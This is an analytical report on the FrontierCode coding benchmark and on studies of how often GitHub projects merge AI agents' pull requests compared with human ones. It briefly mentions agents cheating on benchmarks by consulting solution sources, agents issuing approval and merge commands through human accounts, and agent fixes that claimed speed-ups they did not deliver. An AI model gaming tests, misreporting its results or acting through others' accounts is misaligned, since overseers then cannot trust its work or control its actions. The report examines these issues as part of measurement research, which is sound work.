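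For every task, the maintainer wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the patch. swyx, who worked on the benchmark, puts the total at 3,000, or about 20 per task. Some criteria are *blockers*, faults that would stop the maintainer from merging. The others cover things a maintainer would like but might not insist on, such as readable code. The score for a patch is

score = 0, if it fails any blocker

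score = weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight, otherwise

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. This is closer to an approval rate than the score is, although the score gets more attention. According to Cognition, Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. Its passing patches earned about 93% of the available points (53.8 / 57.6), so blockers accounted for nearly all the points it lost.

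Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and meets its style rules. Several other checks cover problems that SWE-bench does not test for.

In one check, the grader runs the tests that the agent wrote against the original code, before the fix. If they pass there, they cannot detect the bug. This is a neat check on something that METR's maintainer study left out, but it is fairly easy to satisfy, because a test that calls a new function will fail on the old code however little it checks.

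Scope limits penalise patches that touch the wrong files or change too many lines. In some tasks, a language model also checks that the changes stay inside a particular function.

The pylint task fails valid patches over a name. To avoid this, Cognition built a tool in which a language model adapts the tests to the agent's code. If the agent gave its function a different name, the tool can change the name in the tests and then run them as usual. It can instead edit the application code, but the model may then fix a real mistake along with the harmless difference. Finally, a language model reads the patch and grades qualities that no test can measure, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

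The maintainers also tested their own rubrics for the loose and strict grading that OpenAI found elsewhere. Each one acted as a lazy programmer and looked for a wrong solution that would pass, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether it would fail. Cognition, measuring its own product, reports an 81% reduction in errors compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but Lu and colleagues describe the figure in one place as covering only wrong patches that pass and in another as covering all grading errors.

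### A fault that no test would catch

One published task, from a C++ program called jsonschema, shows what this kind of grading adds. The program's code prints warnings in many places, and the maintainer wants all of them to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages.

The difficulty is that some warnings run over several lines. Calling the function again for each line would repeat the prefix, so the maintainer wants one call with all the lines joined to it. In simplified form:

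```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But if the maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning in Opus 4.8's version would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. A test that compares the output cannot catch this, because the output is correct today.

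The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so the patch scores zero. There is a good case for that, because the point of the task was to put all the warnings behind one function, and the patch leaves half of some warnings outside it. But the fix would take a minute, and in a live project the reviewer could leave a comment. FrontierCode gives this patch the same zero as one that doesn't compile, whereas METR asked its maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable.

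### Why the versions don't form a trend

The 13.4% that the best model scored in June is Opus 4.8's result on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main, which adds the next 50 hardest, and 51.8% on Extended, the full set of 150. These results imply that it scored about 13% on the hardest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. How far agents seem to be from writing mergeable code therefore depends greatly on which tasks the score covers.

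Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and the scores changed a lot each time:

| Model | Version 1.0, Main | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Change from 1.1 to 2.0, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | – | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
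| Kimi K3 | – | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Opus 4.8's score rose 12.2 points between June and July, though the model had not changed. The July figure comes from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Cognition's own coding model. Plotting the first two versions of the benchmark as one line would show the best score rising 20.3 points, from 34.3% to 54.6%, but only 8.1 of those points separate Opus 4.8 from Opus 5.5 on the same version.

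According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet, but a run in version 1.1 gets zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. This change should have lowered scores. Since Opus 4.8's score rose anyway, something else in the tasks, the criteria or the way Cognition ran the model must have outweighed it. *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update that also made cheating harder on another coding benchmark, had a smaller effect, moving GPT-5.5's score from 70% to 67% at one setting and from 62% to 64% at another.

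Version 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026 and is harder by design. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More blockers alone can lower a score considerably. If an agent meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them in 60% of its attempts when there are ten and in 49% when there are 14.

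The new version also separates the models more clearly. Cognition tested eight models on both versions, and their scores spanned 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on the new version, while Kimi K3 scored more than 26 points lower, so no fixed number converts one scale to the other.

Comparisons within one version of the benchmark are safer and show quick progress. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) reports that on version 1.0, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main, compared with 13.4% and 34.3% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also scored 11 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, so in this pair at least, the model that passed more tests also did better by the maintainers' criteria.

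The scores for version 2.0 are somewhat out of date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra above Opus 5.5 on a general index of ability. Neither appears to have a public score on FrontierCode 2.0, and a current model could probably score higher than 45.5%.

### Does a high score mean that maintainers would merge the code?

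Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it ranks its own models on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it also trains those models on the same ideas about good engineering that the benchmark uses. This could give its models an advantage even if they have never seen the benchmark's tasks.

The fall in SWE-2's score resembles this, but what Cognition's training added was not specific to version 1.1. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) put the model within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on that version. Among the eight models Cognition later compared, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. But Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and Kimi K3's score fell about as far. SWE-2 led it by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. Cognition also published the table in which its own model came sixth, which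 is some evidence of good faith.

A more serious problem is that Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so outsiders cannot read them and find faults as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition does this to prevent contamination, which is sensible after what happened to SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode's scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

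An independent audit would be especially useful because FrontierCode deliberately grades requirements that the instructions leave out. Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. That is good engineering, but it resembles the SymPy task, where OpenAI faulted the tests for covering two bugs the description didn't mention. An unstated requirement is fair only if a competent developer could have worked it out from the code, and OpenAI used much the same standard when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. Reasonable people will disagree about particular cases, most of which only Cognition and its contributors can see.

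Language models also do part of the grading. They may miss the same faults as the agents, and their verdicts can vary. Fixed formulas would be more consistent. Orlanski, for example, reports on a benchmark that measures how badly an agent's code deteriorates, partly by counting functions with more than ten independent paths through them. But deciding whether a complicated function is justified takes judgment that a maintainer usually has and a formula can't replace.

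Scores also depend on the software that runs each model. Epoch AI notes that the FrontierCode results come from several programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. CAIS uses the same setup for every model it tests on SWE-Bench Pro.

The blockers remain subjective even when several people review each rubric. Hyrax argues that this process makes the judgments more consistent and easier to trace, which is real progress but does not make them objective. For example, another maintainer might have merged the patch despite the `LOG_WARNING()` blocker and tidied up the remaining lines later.

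These rubrics also seem to have no published golden baseline. METR's was 68%, and FrontierCode may well be stricter. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Some of those differences probably exist because the maintainers reshaped the tasks, but the audits often revealed subtle errors in the merged code, including a security flaw that Cognition reported to the project. If many merged changes would fail a blocker, a score of 45.5% understates how much of Opus 5.5's work maintainers would accept.

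Nobody appears to have checked FrontierCode scores against real merges. The closest evidence is Hua's study of the export ban, which found no clear difference in merge rates between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 scored 12 points higher on Main. But the developers mostly merged their own work, so the study is a weak test of whether the scores predict merges.

A proper check would give maintainers some patches that passed the rubrics, some that failed, and some written by humans, without telling them which were which. If the rubrics measure mergeability, the maintainers should approve far more of the patches that passed. Cognition already works with more than 20 people who could do the reviews, although the test would be fairer with maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics.

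## How often are AI pull requests merged on GitHub, compared with human ones?

GitHub projects merge most of the pull requests that coding agents open, but they usually merge a larger share of those that people write. In the two most careful comparisons, the difference within the same projects is about 4 to 10 percentage points. Published merge rates for a single agent vary much more. Rates for Copilot, GitHub's own agent, range from 38% to 87%, mainly because researchers count different pull requests.

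### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research draws on AIDev, a public dataset of AI agents' pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan built for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). They searched GitHub for the marks that five agents leave on their work. OpenAI's Codex, Copilot and the code editor Cursor put their changes on branches whose names begin with the agent's name, such as `codex/`. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, and Anthropic's Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the description.

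The dataset has grown quickly. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the August 2025 version, while *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a later one with a sixth agent. Most studies look only at popular repositories, as measured by stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users.

| Data up to | All agent pull requests | Those in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 (at least 500 stars) |
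| 1 August 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 (over 100 stars) |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.7 million | 71,677 (over 100 stars) |

Codex opened 65% of the pull requests to popular repositories in the August version of the dataset. It still accounts for about half in the latest version, according to *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), so any average over the whole dataset depends heavily on Codex.

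AIDev omits work by agents that leave no mark and code that reaches a project without a pull request. These gaps are large for Claude Code, which people mostly run on their own machines. Khosravani and Mockus (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026) searched the commits of more than 180 million repositories and compared the results with AIDev. A count based on pull requests missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they found through commits.

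Counts of AI pull requests also depend on the mark used to identify them. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard that tracks public pull requests, lists 17,009 by Claude Code since May 2025. The software developer Simon Willison found about 146,000 in October 2025 by searching for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code".

Even a clear mark shows only that an agent took part, not how much of the final code it wrote. AIDev also doesn't record the agent's working session or results that a developer threw away without opening a pull request.

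### Why Copilot's rate is 45% in one paper and 68% in another

Two papers start from the same 33,596 pull requests but report different merge rates. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports 45% for Copilot and 83% for Codex, a gap of 38 points. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports 68% and 78%, a gap of 10 points.

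| Agent | Rahman and colleagues, average over task types | Same data, weighted by number of pull requests | Pinna and colleagues | Share of pull requests that Pinna and colleagues kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 78% | 9% |
| Cursor | 67% | 65% | 75% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 59% | 72% | 30% |
| Devin | 55% | 54% | 62% | 47% |
| Copilot | 45% | 43% | 68% | 44% |

Rahman and colleagues divided the number of merged pull requests by the number submitted, so a pull request that was still open counted as a failure. They calculated this rate for each type of task and then took a plain average. For Claude Code, eight pull requests about build settings therefore counted as much as 250 about new features. Weighting by the number of pull requests lowers Claude Code's rate from 66% to 59%, but Copilot's by only two points.

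Pinna and colleagues left out open pull requests. In the June 2025 version of AIDev, projects had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests and closed 32.1% without merging them. Leaving out the nearly 30% that were still open raises the merge rate from 38% to 54% (38.2 ÷ 70.3). If the same share was open in the August data, leaving them out would raise Copilot's rate there from 43% to about 61%. But the open share may have been smaller. It is about 16% in the latest version, according to figures in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), and leaving out that share would raise the rate only to 51%. Leaving out open pull requests therefore explains roughly a third to three quarters of the difference between 43% and 68%.

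The rest must come from two other filters. Pinna and colleagues kept only repositories with permissive licences, and only pull requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. The second filter probably explains why Codex's rate fell, since leaving out open pull requests can only raise a rate. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests had no review comments. People seem to merge the typical Codex pull request without discussion and to discuss the more doubtful ones.

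Both papers' figures are correct, but they measure different things. Rahman and colleagues measured the share of submitted pull requests that projects had merged by a certain date. Pinna and colleagues counted only pull requests that had received a visible response and a final decision, and measured how many of those were merged.

An agent can appear better or worse than humans depending on whether open pull requests are counted. Logicstar's dashboard lists 204,823 pull requests opened with Cursor's agent. Projects have closed 134,423 of them, including 112,562 that they merged, so they merged 84% of the closed pull requests but only 55% of all those opened. For human pull requests, the rates are 80% and 72%, which puts Cursor slightly ahead by the first measure and 17 points behind by the second. Logicstar leaves out open pull requests because they haven't yet succeeded or failed. That is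 reasonable for a pull request opened yesterday, but one that has been open for six months has probably failed. A fairer method gives every pull request the same amount of time, as Hua did by counting merges within a week.

The merge rate also depends on when a pull request is opened. According to Logicstar, Copilot opens a draft pull request without prior approval, whereas Codex opens one only after a person has approved the result. For example, a hypothetical agent might do 70 out of 100 jobs well, with projects merging all the good work and none of the bad. If it opens a pull request for every job, its merge rate is 70%. If developers first review the results and discard 25 of the 30 failures, the agent opens 75 pull requests and its merge rate is 93%, although it is no better at programming.

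### Easy tasks and Simpson's paradox

Merge rates also vary with the type of task. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects merged 84% of chores (routine maintenance) and 82% of documentation changes, but 66% of new features, 66% of bug fixes, 62% of changes to tests and 55% of performance improvements. The last figure comes from a small sample, as even the full set of 33,596 pull requests contains only 340 for performance. But Qi and colleagues checked 1,262 performance fixes in the later version of AIDev and found a similar rate of 57% among those that projects had closed.

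Maintainers may be less strict about documentation because a mistake there rarely breaks anything. Whatever the reason, an agent that gets more of the easy work will have a higher overall rate, and this can reverse the order of two agents. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pull requests each:

| | Documentation | Features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 720 of 800 merged (90%) | 120 of 200 merged (60%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
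| Agent B | 184 of 200 merged (92%) | 520 of 800 merged (65%) | 704 of 1,000 (70%) |

Agent B does better on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is 14 points lower because 80% of its work is on features. This is called *Simpson's paradox*. Comparing the agents on each type of task separately avoids the problem, as does calculating what each would score with the same mix of tasks.

Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, Copilot's overall merge rate would still be 43% if it had Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate on each type of task. Differences in the mix of tasks, at least in these broad categories, therefore explain none of the 40-point gap between the two agents.

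Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in whether pull requests are merged. Merge rates differ by 29 percentage points between chores and performance work, which is more than they differ between agents on most tasks. Bug fixes are an important exception, since projects merged 83% of Codex's fixes and 46% of Devin's, a difference of 37 points. The categories are also crude, because a language model assigned them from the title and description, and a "fix" can be a corrected typo or a week's work.

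### Comparisons with human pull requests

In the June 2025 data, Li and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with 6,628 human ones from the same group of popular repositories. Projects had merged 76.8% of the human pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's, and between 38% and 53% of those from each of the other four agents. These rates count open pull requests as unmerged. However, each agent worked in a different selection of those repositories, and some projects merge nearly everything. The comparison does not adjust for these differences.

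Merge rates can depend heavily on the choice of repositories. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 agent pull requests that 489 Python projects had closed by November 2025. The projects had merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's. Adjusting statistically for differences between repositories reversed the order, with estimated rates of 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, although the adjusted difference is not statistically significant. The adjusted rates for Cursor, Copilot and Devin were 64%, 60% and 43%. The human rate was about 85%, but the researchers did not adjust it in the same way.

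*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers in 157 projects had made with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without it. Of the pull requests that were no longer open, projects had merged 83.8% of the Claude Code ones and 91.0% of the human ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 percentage points.

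Of the pull requests that were merged, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones went in without further changes, so revision was common for both. Multiplying these shares by the merge rates shows that projects merged 46% of all closed Claude Code pull requests exactly as submitted, compared with 53% of human ones.

Matching by author removes differences in skill and reputation, but not in the work. The developers used Claude Code more for tests, documentation and restructuring code. They also chose which of its results to submit. All the Claude Code pull requests date from February to April 2025, the agent's first nine weeks.

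A much larger study covers *infrastructure as code*, the files that tell cloud services which servers, networks and permissions to set up. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 such pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. They separated disclosed agents, where the agent opened the pull request or left a mark on it, from undisclosed ones, where the pull request looked human but at least one commit inside it carried an agent's mark. The differences from humans below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

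| | Humans | Undisclosed agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 199,343 | 27,842 | 10,779 |
| Merge rate | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Raw difference | – | +8.5 (2.3) | −2.6 (2.5) |
| Adjusted for size, tool and month | – | +6.2 (1.3) | −4.2 (1.8) |
| Also within the same repository | – | −4.0 (1.2) | −10.4 (2.4) |

These merge rates apparently count open pull requests as unmerged, since projects merged 85% to 92% of the human pull requests they had decided on, depending on the type.

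Undisclosed agents have the highest overall merge rate, but within a given repository their pull requests are merged less often than human ones. This is a case of Simpson's paradox caused by differences between repositories rather than tasks, since developers use these agents mostly in projects that merge a large share of pull requests. The merge rate for human pull requests is 86.2% in repositories with undisclosed agents and 75.6% elsewhere.

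The type of change explains little of the difference. Barrak and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample with at most 50 pull requests per repository from each group. Within repositories, they found differences of 2.1 points for undisclosed agents and 8.4 points for disclosed ones. Neither difference changed when they adjusted for whether the pull request created, repaired, upgraded or otherwise altered the infrastructure.

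Who opens the pull request seems to matter more, at least for some agents. Projects merged 86.6% of pull requests when a developer submitted Copilot's commits, but only 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request. For Claude the two rates were almost equal, at 88.3% and 89.8%. A developer who submits Copilot's work has probably checked it first and may also be someone the maintainers trust, but these data cannot separate the two effects.

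The comparison also depends on which pull requests count as human. Automation bots, such as programs that update a project's dependencies, opened about a third of the pull requests that had no visible sign of an agent, and projects merged only 51.8% of theirs. If Barrak and colleagues had counted the bots and the undisclosed agents as human, the human merge rate would have been about 71% instead of 78.9%, below the 76.3% for disclosed agents. The human group must still contain some undetected AI-written code, which would make the remaining differences look smaller than they are.

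### Do these rates describe current agents?

Nobody seems to have published merge rates month by month through 2026. Barrak and colleagues come closest, but they give merge rates only for their whole study period, which ended before today's leading models came out. Most of their agent pull requests are fairly recent, because the monthly number rose from under 100 before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026.

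The mix of agents has changed as well. Claude Code opened 1.4% of the pull requests to popular repositories in the August 2025 version of AIDev. By the summer of 2026 it was opening about 71,000 public pull requests per weekday, compared with 23,000 for Codex and 3,000 for Copilot, according to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*. Part of this change may come from better detection, but an average dominated by the Codex of mid-2025 is a poor guide to the agents people use now. Logicstar's totals are probably old too, since its 2.1 million Codex pull requests are only slightly more than the 1.9 million Willison counted in October 2025.

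Public data also cover only a small part of agents' pull requests. The agents that Amplifying tracks opened roughly 3.3 million public pull requests a month between May and August 2026, while GitHub counted 110 million by agents in September. Growth over those months explains some of the difference, but most of the rest is presumably in private repositories, where outsiders can't see what gets merged.

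Merge rates seem to change slowly even as models improve. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's rate rose from about 60% to 80% over the 32 weeks to the end of July 2025, but they saw no consistent trend for the other agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and found rates between 64% and 68%, with no significant change. Merge rates also barely changed in Hua's study of 2026 upgrades, though most of the developers in it were merging their own work.

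Agents can improve while their merge rate stays flat, because people may give them harder work as they get better. For example, the share of Devin's pull requests that added new features rose by about ten points while its merge rate went up. If people always delegated tasks up to the same level of risk, the merge rate would stay constant no matter how capable the agents became.

### Why a merge rate is not comparable to a benchmark score

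Li and colleagues compared the three main agents' merge rates of 35% to 64% with the best systems' scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and saw a large gap between benchmarks and real work. The gap may be real, but this comparison cannot measure it. Every human-written reference patch in SWE-bench passes the tests, so human work scores 100% there by design, while human pull requests on GitHub had a merge rate of 76.8% in the same data as the agents'. Part of the apparent gap would therefore exist even if the agents were as good as people.

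Merge rates also depend on which tasks people give agents and which results they submit as pull requests, whereas a benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and counts every result. The sizes of these selection effects are mostly unknown, so a merge rate cannot be converted into a benchmark score or vice versa.

These effects may help explain why the difference between agents and humans is so much smaller on GitHub than in METR's blind reviews, where it was 29 points. The maintainers in those reviews judged unrevised first drafts on tasks that no one had chosen to suit an agent. The GitHub comparisons show that projects merge agents' work nearly as often as human work when developers decide what to delegate and what to submit.

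Merging a change doesn't guarantee that it works. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes to check whether they made the code faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement by the researchers' standard, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Of 23 rejected fixes that the researchers also reran, only six delivered the claimed improvement. The merged fixes did better, but the researchers chose the two groups differently and ran each rejected fix only three times, so this is weak evidence about how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad.

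## What besides code quality decides whether an AI pull request is merged?

Anyone who controls a repository can merge or close a pull request without reading it. A merge rate still counts a merged request as a success for the agent and a closed one as a failure, so it can make agents look better or worse at programming than they are.

### Merges without a recorded review

Most agent pull requests show no visible sign of human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 agent pull requests to popular repositories in the August 2025 version of AIDev. They found no recorded review on 61% and only agents' reviews on another 23%. A person left a comment or review on the remaining 16%.

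People may well have read the other 84%. If a maintainer reads a patch, finds nothing wrong and merges it without comment, GitHub doesn't record that anyone read it. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 69.9% of the agents' and 69.2% of the humans' had no recorded human review, so whether a review is recorded seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code.

The difference is clearer in what people do when they take part. Among pull requests with a recorded review, people reviewed 25% of those written by humans without any agent's help, but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a style error, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests.

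Records can also overstate how much attention people gave a pull request. In crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, a maintainer's account posted a comment saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review on 220 of 283 agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues found that on 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone but the pull request's author. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where agents issued approval and merge commands through human accounts, although a person may have told them to. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated approver on only 0.24% of merged agent pull requests, but it relies on account type, which would not reveal an agent working through a person's login.

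### Authors who merge, discard or repair agents' work

Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. Such a developer can often merge the pull request alone. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), submitters themselves merged 77.5% of the agent pull requests that were merged, compared with 57.6% of the human ones.

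In Qi and colleagues' data on performance fixes, people who ran Codex, Claude Code or Cursor merged 81% to 95% of their agents' accepted fixes themselves. They merged 209 of these 306 fixes within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comment from a person. One of the quick merges was in wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio. Codex had written 19 lines to store a recording's frequency data so that zooming in would not recalculate it, and the owner merged the fix after four minutes. The new code checks whether it has already stored data for the current recording, but it never saves which recording the data came from, so the check always fails and the program still repeats the calculation every time.

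A quick merge can still be careful, since the developer may have watched the agent work and tested the result before opening the pull request. In that case, the developer had already decided the code was worth keeping, and the merge rate leaves out whatever they threw away. For example, de Icaza looked through other people's copies of SwiftTerm and found one in which someone had apparently set an agent to fix all of the project's open issues. He judged that the fixes weren't worth merging, but nobody had submitted them, so they didn't lower any agent's merge rate.

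Reviewers also help fix some agents' work before it is merged. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged agent pull requests and found that reviewers had helped with 56 of them (15%). In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer added commits. The help mostly concerned missing tests, build settings and project conventions. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167.

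### Approval and merging in five projects

Qi and colleagues also analyzed a reviewer's approval separately from the merge. For this, they collected pull requests of every kind, not just performance fixes, from January to June 2025 in the five repositories with the most pull requests from both agents and people. After removing bots and AI-written work from the human group, they had 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, and 953 human ones.

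| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merge rate if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merge rate if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Overall merge rate | 41% | 80% |

Once an outsider had approved a pull request, its chance of being merged was almost the same whether an agent or a person had written it. Qi and colleagues therefore attribute the agents' disadvantage to the approval step. But the table also shows that agents' unapproved pull requests were merged less often than people's, and this difference had a larger effect on the agents' merge rate. If outsiders had approved agents' work as often as human work and nothing else had changed, the agents' merge rate would have risen from 41% to 56%. If approvals had stayed the same but agents' unapproved work had been merged at the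 human rate of 61%, it would have risen to 73%.

Most of the gap therefore comes from merges that no outsider approved. When the work in those merges was human, its author did the merging 88% of the time, whereas Devin works from a bot account and depends on someone else to merge. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, agents were slightly ahead, at 39% to 35%. That measure undercounts accepted human work, though, because it leaves out every pull request that was approved and then merged by its author.

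The near-identical merge rates after approval are weak evidence that the code was equally good. Approving a pull request usually means agreeing to merge it, so we would expect a rate of about 95% no matter who wrote the code. The data also can't show why reviewers approved fewer of the agents' pull requests. The reviewers may have found worse code, cared less about the tasks, or felt no duty to answer a bot.

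The five projects also review pull requests differently. At Airbyte, outsiders approved 43% of agent pull requests and 10% of human ones, but 94% of the human ones were merged because authors merged their own. At crewAI, outsiders approved 11% of agent pull requests and 72% of human ones.

Two pull requests at crewAI come close to an experiment because they made the same change. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text in the prompt sent to the language model. The maintainer's account posted an automated review two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code can't explain the different outcomes, although the bug may have become more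 pressing in the meantime.

A project's record of merging agent pull requests also predicts whether it will accept new ones. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes they decided on, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Adding this record to Qi and colleagues' statistical model of acceptance improved the model more than adding any group of facts about the fixes did. Fixes that came with tests were accepted no more often than those without.

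Code quality still seems to matter within a project. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and repository, with one fix merged and the other rejected. The model wasn't told which was which, and it picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because that fix was easier to read or added fewer new mechanisms. Some merged fixes may have looked better because reviewers had already asked for changes, and some of these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data. Even so, 33 out of 40 is hard to explain if maintainers were deciding at random or by reputation alone.

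### Pull requests that fail for other reasons

AI pull requests often go unmerged for reasons other than faulty code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 unmerged agent pull requests, 562 of which were still available to read. No person had responded meaningfully to 228 of these (41%). Another 142 (25%) duplicated work in other pull requests, and 133 (24%) had faults in the code, mostly failed builds or tests. A few were never meant to be merged, including some labelled in their titles as tests that should not be merged.

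Peralta and colleagues found a similar result in a different sample, which excluded pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Of 353 rejections, 36% followed a visible technical failure, 31% had causes such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible explanation. Some of the unexplained rejections were surely due to bad code, so the true share of technical failures is between 36% and 69%.

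Projects merged 63% of the 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample. Leaving out the rejections caused by duplication, inactivity and the like would raise the rate to about 71%, and also leaving out the unexplained rejections would raise it to 83%. The 83% figure is too high, and even 71% is a fair measure of the agents' ability only if the duplicates and abandoned patches don't reflect it. An agent that checked for existing work before starting would have avoided some of the duplicates.

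The mix of causes also varies by agent, which makes rankings by merge rate less reliable. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that failed tests accounted for 50 of Codex's 91 unmerged bug fixes. Inactivity accounted for 27 of Devin's 50. For Copilot, the most common cause was that another pull request had already resolved the issue, which accounted for 47 of 148. Devin's figure partly reflects its setting to close a pull request after a week without activity. In Qi and colleagues' data, 26 of the 37 fixes Devin closed this way had received no comment from a person.

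### Slop and the queue for review

Maintainers call low-quality AI contributions *slop*. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels used that word or similar ones. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, with the monthly number rising from 62 in January to 335 in July. Of the 1,786, projects had merged 11 and closed 97.9% without merging, half of those within about six hours.

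The 97.9% can't serve as a merge rate for AI-written code, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they have decided to refuse. The pull requests also came from only 76 repositories, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied 42%. The search missed every project that closes such work without labelling it, so the real number of refused AI pull requests must be higher.

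Raskin and colleagues' detailed count shows that maintainers gave no reason for 439 of these pull requests, about a quarter of the total, although their text says this happened in most cases. Only 100 of the 439 came from outside the two largest repositories. Giving no reason was still the most common response. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, said that the changes made no sense in 122, and said only that the work looked AI-generated in 117. Only 14% of contributors had disclosed using AI at the start, so maintainers were often guessing, and some of the rejected work may have been written by humans.

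Maintainers think the problem is much bigger than these labels suggest. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were slop. That figure averages the impressions of 111 people, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to respond. If it is right and projects merge almost none of the slop, the overall merge rate cannot rise much above 75%, however good the other pull requests are.

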